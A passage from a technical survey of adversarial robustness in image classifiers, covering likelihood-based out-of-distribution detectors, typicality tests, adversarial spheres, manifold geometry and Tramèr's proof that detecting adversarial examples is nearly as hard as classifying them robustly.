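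The likelihood ratio did well on both pairs, although Ren and colleagues chose its settings using other foreign images. On bacterial DNA, it improved the result only from 62.6% to 75.5%. WAIC is less dependable. Ren and colleagues obtained just 22.1% with it on Fashion-MNIST, and Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the published results. Choi and colleagues themselves found its success puzzling. In a test with simple Gaussians, the origin still received the most normal WAIC score. WAIC also failed to detect CIFAR-10 photographs flipped upside down, scoring 50.4%, presumably because flipping an image leaves its textures intact.

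The typicality test by Nalisnick and colleagues rejects inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. It takes a batch of inputs, averages their negative log-likelihoods, and measures how far the result is from the average for the training data. Repeated random batches of held-out clean images show how large a difference to expect by chance. With false alarms between 1% and 5%, it flagged these shares of foreign batches:

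| Model and training data | Foreign data | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Detection fails completely in the last row because letters and clothing had almost identical likelihoods, and larger batches can't fix that. When Glow was trained on CelebA, CIFAR-10 images had an average likelihood closer to that of the training faces than new faces did. Checking for likelihoods that are too high as well as too low therefore helps only when foreign data and normal data have different likelihoods.

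### From foreign images to small perturbations

A model's success at detecting images from other datasets is weak evidence that it can detect attacks within a budget ε, and a model can even fail at one and succeed at the other. PixelCNN assigns higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to its training data, yet it caught nearly all oblivious attacks in the experiment by Uesato and colleagues. House numbers are smoother than most photographs, while an ordinary attack makes an image less smooth.

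An image of a house number is far from every CIFAR-10 photograph, and nobody has adjusted it to pass a test. An attacked photograph most likely starts in the typical set, so to evade a typicality test, the attacker only has to keep the photograph's likelihood roughly unchanged.

That is a mild restriction. Let g be the gradient of the classifier's loss and ρ the cosine of the angle between g and the gradient of the detector's score. If the attacker takes a small step of Euclidean length ε that leaves the score unchanged, the largest possible increase in the loss is about:

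ε · ‖g‖ · √(1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.3, the attacker keeps 95% of the effect. Holding the score fixed removes one of 3,072 directions, and holding five scores fixed removes at most five. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that likelihood ratios, WAIC, complexity corrections and typicality tests all reduce an input to one or a few numbers. Its method keeps many more of the model's internal values, but it judges batches rather than single inputs.

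Some repairs could make attacks harder to detect. A noise-like perturbation raises an image's negative log-likelihood under the density model, but it usually makes the compressed file larger too. Subtracting the file size, as Serrà and colleagues do, would then cancel part of the increase that signals an attack. Compression has no useful gradient, which might hinder a simple attack, but attackers can work around that with BPDA or a gradient-free search.

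WAIC did pass one adversarial test. Choi and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to create inputs with high likelihood under a variational autoencoder trained on MNIST. All of them had higher likelihoods under that autoencoder than real digits did, yet WAIC detected every one. This shows that a perturbation that raises the likelihood under one model may not raise it under others. But the variance across five models is as differentiable as the likelihood itself, so an attacker who has all five can add it to the objective and search for inputs to which the models assign similar likelihoods.

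## Would a perfect model of clean data be enough?

A perfect model of clean data would be enough only if inputs from different classes always lay far enough apart. A nearly perfect model may fail even then, because very rare errors can lie close to most inputs.

Suppose a defender knows the exact joint distribution of clean inputs and labels, p(x, y). They can detect attacks by rejecting every input that never occurs as clean data, so an attacker has to turn one possible clean input into another. For photographs, the clean region probably has no sharp edge, because sensor noise gives even slightly odd images a small probability. The defender would still have to choose how improbable an input must be before they reject it.

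The defender can classify inputs with Bayes' rule, which gives the lowest possible error rate on clean data but is undefined where the density of the clean data is zero. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), such a classifier can have adversarial examples only if the clean data leave out some inputs that have a correct label.

Bayes' rule can also fail where the density is positive. If 90% of the clean inputs identical to x′ are dogs, the rule labels x′ a dog, but an attacker may have made it from a cat. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) studies a different rule, which makes the fewest errors after the worst permitted perturbation. In its examples, this rule's boundary often lies near the ordinary Bayes boundary, but finding it requires a norm and a limit on perturbation size as well as the clean distribution.

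Purification also needs a measure of distance from the input. The most probable image overall doesn't depend on the input, so the purifier has to search among images near the input, and the density doesn't determine how near they must be.

### Rare errors close to most points

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a dataset whose true distribution they knew. In this dataset, now usually called adversarial spheres, each input is a point with 500 coordinates on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on.

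A neural network trained on 50 million random points made no errors on 20 million new ones. It was then attacked with a version of PGD that rescales the point to its original length after every step. This keeps the point on its own sphere, so its correct label and true density never change. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

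A simpler network shows how a classifier can be so accurate and still have such errors. After a rotation of the input, it computes a weighted sum of squares and answers "outer" if the sum exceeds 1:

α₁x₁² + α₂x₂² + … + α₅₀₀x₅₀₀²

This classifier is perfect if every weight α lies between 0.59 (1/1.3²) and 1. On a random inner point, each squared coordinate is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average weight. If the average is 0.8, the classifier is almost always right, even if one weight is 1.2. But an attacker can move the point along the sphere until nearly all its length lies in that coordinate. The sum then approaches 1.2, and the classifier labels the point "outer".

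When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random points, although more than half of its weights were outside the correct range. With unlimited fresh training data, it reached a perfect solution. When they started training from a perfect solution, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps while the average loss kept falling. This can happen because training minimizes the average loss, which can fall even as the network begins to misclassify rare inputs.

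### Why the errors can't stay far away

In many dimensions, most points on a sphere are close to an error, even when errors are rare. Each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n, or 0.045 when n = 500. Suppose a classifier mislabels the 1% of points on the inner sphere with the highest first coordinate, which form a cap around one pole. The cap starts at a first coordinate of about 2.33 × 0.045 = 0.104. A typical point has a first coordinate near 0, so it is about 0.1 from an error.

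A cap is the best arrangement for the defender, because any other set of the same size lies closer to the average point. For an error rate μ, the greatest possible average distance is approximately:

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Lowering the error rate from one in a hundred to one in ten million raises the distance only from 0.10 to 0.23.

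This calculation depends on data that spread equally in all directions, which images don't. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the data but lay at an average distance of 6.59. A standard network got 0.7% of the data wrong, and its errors lay at an average distance of 1.3. The shape of the MNIST data therefore doesn't force errors to be so close, and better training could move them further away.

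### Could a joint model notice the mistake?

All points on one sphere have the same true density, so no threshold on that density can separate the adversarial points from the rest. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, on this dataset, nothing about an adversarial point suggests tampering.

Fetaya and colleagues object that the defender compares the input with the model's density, not the true one. An attacker has to move the input to where the model is wrong, and the defender can detect some of these errors. As with any generative classifier, the defender can reject an input that scores unusually low with both labels. But if the wrong label gets a normal score and beats the correct one, the defender accepts the input with the wrong label.

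The objection therefore holds only if the wrong class never gets a normal score near a clean input. A model with exactly correct joint likelihoods meets this condition on the spheres, because each class has zero density on the other's sphere. Such a model would also label every point correctly, leaving no errors to detect. Ordinary training does not ensure that an imperfect model meets the condition, and an attacker would look for places where the condition fails.

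The experiments on the spheres can't settle the dispute, because they used ordinary classifiers without a joint density. Fetaya and colleagues also point out that the two classes don't overlap. A joint model that mislabels part of a sphere must give the wrong class some probability where its true probability is zero, which makes the model infinitely far from the true distribution by one standard measure. Their own construction uses overlapping classes, which avoids this problem, and it still allows undetectable attacks on a nearly perfect model.

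### Directions that lead off the data

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, locate the weakness in the space around the clean data. They assume that clean data form a k-dimensional surface in d-dimensional space, and call the difference, d − k, the codimension. A classifier can be correct everywhere on the surface and still be wrong just beside it. To resist every perturbation of length up to ε, it has to be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the surface. The tube has all d dimensions, but ordinary training examples come only from the surface inside it.

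To vary the codimension without changing the task, they placed two circles, with radii 1 and 3, in spaces of increasing dimension. They sampled each circle densely, with 1,000 training points, so gaps in the data could hardly explain the errors. Networks became steadily less robust as the codimension grew. The perturbations also pointed almost straight off the circles, and in codimension 500, 93% of the one-step perturbations were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the data.

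Haldar, Xing and Song later proved a version of this account for two-layer networks in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024). A larger gap between the ambient and intrinsic dimensions makes the network more vulnerable to perturbations off the surface but doesn't change its accuracy on clean data.

This account supports purification, because a perfect projector would remove a perturbation at a right angle to the data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested something similar with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. It correctly labelled nearly all the attacked points near the circles, but those attacks were designed to fool the networks. On MNIST, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, it kept 78% accuracy under attacks that lowered an adversarially trained network to 0%. An attack designed for nearest neighbours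 fooled it, but the altered images began to look like the digit the attacker wanted.

But training examples can be a poor substitute for the true surface. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes that nearest-neighbour classification fails on the adversarial spheres. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are about r√2 apart, or 1.84 for the outer sphere (r = 1.3). A random outer point is only about √(1 + 1.3²) = 1.64 from a random inner one, so its nearest training example usually has the wrong label. A projector onto the exact spheres would only need to correct the point's distance from the centre.

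### Errors on and off the manifold

The spheres and the circles illustrate different attacks, and a classifier can be vulnerable to both. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) studies them separately. It defines an on-manifold adversarial example as a possible clean image that the classifier gets wrong and whose original label is still the most probable one under the true distribution. The last condition excludes a 5 that the attacker has redrawn as a 6.

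One experiment used images of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, generated with known shifts, rotations and other transformations, so the manifold of clean images was known exactly. Projecting ordinary attacked images onto this manifold almost always recovered the original image. On-manifold attacks, which changed the transformation instead of individual pixels, also succeeded but were much harder to find.

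The recovery result supports purification less than it seems to. The projection kept the font and the letter fixed at their true values, so it could not have turned an A into a B. A real purifier would not be given the letter, so it could make that mistake.

Stutz and colleagues then varied the number of training images. More data lowered ordinary test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks, so they consider on-manifold errors to be failures of generalisation. But for ordinarily trained classifiers, more data barely changed the success rate of unrestricted attacks. Better accuracy on clean data therefore doesn't seem to protect a classifier against attacks that leave the manifold, though a projector could help against these.

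*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) gives further evidence of that potential benefit. It used images from generative models and found that classifiers were much more robust when every attacked image also had to come from the model. A projector would impose roughly that restriction. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) explains that the restriction can never help the attacker, because an unrestricted attack can use every generated image and many others.

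But a perfect projector leaves on-manifold errors unchanged, as with the attacks inside the range of Defense-GAN's generator, and it can also move an input along the manifold. An attacked input lies within ε of the clean original, so the clean input nearest to it is also at most ε away. The projector returns that nearest input, which can be up to 2ε from the original, so the classifier has to label every clean input within that distance correctly. A perfect joint model of images and labels would include such a classifier, unlike a perfect model of images alone.

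### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that if computing time doesn't matter, rejecting attacked inputs is almost as hard as labelling them correctly, with a difference of at most a factor of two in the perturbation budget.

A detector here is a classifier that may also reject. It is robust on a clean input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never rejects:

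1. Run the detector on the input x′. If it accepts x′, return its label.
2. If it rejects x′, search for an input within ε/2 of x′ that it accepts, and return that input's label.
3. If no such input exists, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, to x′. The search in step 2 always succeeds, because the detector accepts x, and x is within ε/2 of x′. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so the detector's label for it must be correct. The new classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every clean input where the detector was robust at ε.

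Step 2 closely resembles purification, since it replaces a suspicious input with a nearby acceptable one. But an exact search through a neural network's inputs takes far too much computation, so the proof doesn't supply a practical classifier. A fast detector could still exist where no fast classifier does. The proof also requires a true distance measure, so it doesn't apply to attacks that cover part of an image with a patch.

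However, the construction needs no extra training data, so if a detector works, its data must already be sufficient to train a classifier that is robust to perturbations half as large. Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power, so a detector that implies an extraordinary classifier deserves suspicion. This argument rests on experience and is not part of the proof, because nobody has ruled out that a long search at test time could make a classifier robust.

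He also proves the converse. A defender with a classifier robust at ε/2 can turn it into a detector by rejecting any input if some other input within ε/2 gets a different label. The detector is robust at ε, but its accuracy on clean inputs may be no better than the original classifier's robust accuracy.

### Checking published detection results

Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 implied classifiers far more robust than the best known at the time. One detector reportedly kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations with a Euclidean length of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at a length of 1.45, where the best had 30%. In the same comparison, the results for the detector by Yin and colleagues, which has one adversarially trained network per class, implied at least 90% accuracy at a length of 0.85, where the best classifier had 66%.

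Most of the 14 papers had not tested adaptive attacks. In one that had, the perturbation budget on MNIST was 8.9, more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget can replace many digits with digits of another class, so no detector could be as robust as the paper reported.

The PixelCNN detector's results against oblivious attacks would also have failed this test. The detector missed 0.3% of attacks and rejected 1% of clean images. Combined with a classifier that misclassifies 5% of clean images, its total error is at most 6.3%, or about 94% robust accuracy at 8/255. This implies a classifier with about 94% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best result Tramèr lists without extra training data is 79%. A reader could have suspected that the detector's figure was too high without running the joint attack that reduced detection to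 0%.

The comparison has to use current classifiers. An adversarially trained network with 74% accuracy at 8/255 would imply a slow detector with about 74% at 16/255, so a detection claim at that level is no longer implausible. Passing the test shows only that the claim doesn't imply a breakthrough in classification, not that the detector works.

Certified defences, whose accuracy comes with a proof, closely match the factor of two. Tramèr compares a classifier with 39% certified accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255 with a detector that reaches 37% at 8/255.

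### When the nearest clean input has another label

A density over inputs measures how plausible an image is, not which label is right. Swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" on every photograph would leave the density unchanged. A purifier that models only images therefore has to assume that the nearest plausible image has the same label as the original.

Projecting an input onto the clean data can still lead to the wrong label, even with a perfect model. Suppose each input is a single number, clean cats lie between 0 and 1, clean dogs lie between 1.3 and 2.3, and the attacker can change an input by at most ε = 0.2. The attacker moves a cat from 1.0 to 1.2. No clean input has that value, so a perfect detector rejects it. But a perfect projector moves it to the nearest clean value, 1.3, which is a dog. Changing the rule can't fix this, because the attacker could also have moved a dog from 1.3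 to 1.2, and any classifier that has to label 1.2 will get one of the two wrong.

The gap between the classes is 0.3, which is more than ε but less than 2ε. In general, the gap has these consequences:

| Gap between classes | Perfect detector with correct labels | Perfect projector |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2ε | Never accepts an input under a wrong label | Always returns the original class |
| Between ε and 2ε | Never accepts an input under a wrong label | Can return another class |
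| Less than ε | Can accept an input from another class | Can return another class |

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proves that if classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can withstand every perturbation up to r by choosing the class whose clean region is nearest. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the paper found that the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels was 0.212, or about 54/255. This is well above the 16/255 separation required for the usual perturbation budget of 8/255.

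The gap is smaller for some kinds of image. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports a smallest distance between classes of 0.07, or about 18 steps, among 10,000 traffic signs. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the smallest distance is 0.27, but it falls to 0.212 in the full training set of 50,000. Larger samples contain closer pairs, so neither figure is the true distance between the classes. Yang and colleagues also caution that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution.

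Classes that lie too close together probably don't account for most failures on CIFAR-10. *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes theoretical estimates of the lowest possible error under attack, and these are lower than the error of the best defences. However, the estimates also depend on the available images, and Bartoldson and colleagues' study of human accuracy suggests that even a perfect model could not recover every label at 8/255.
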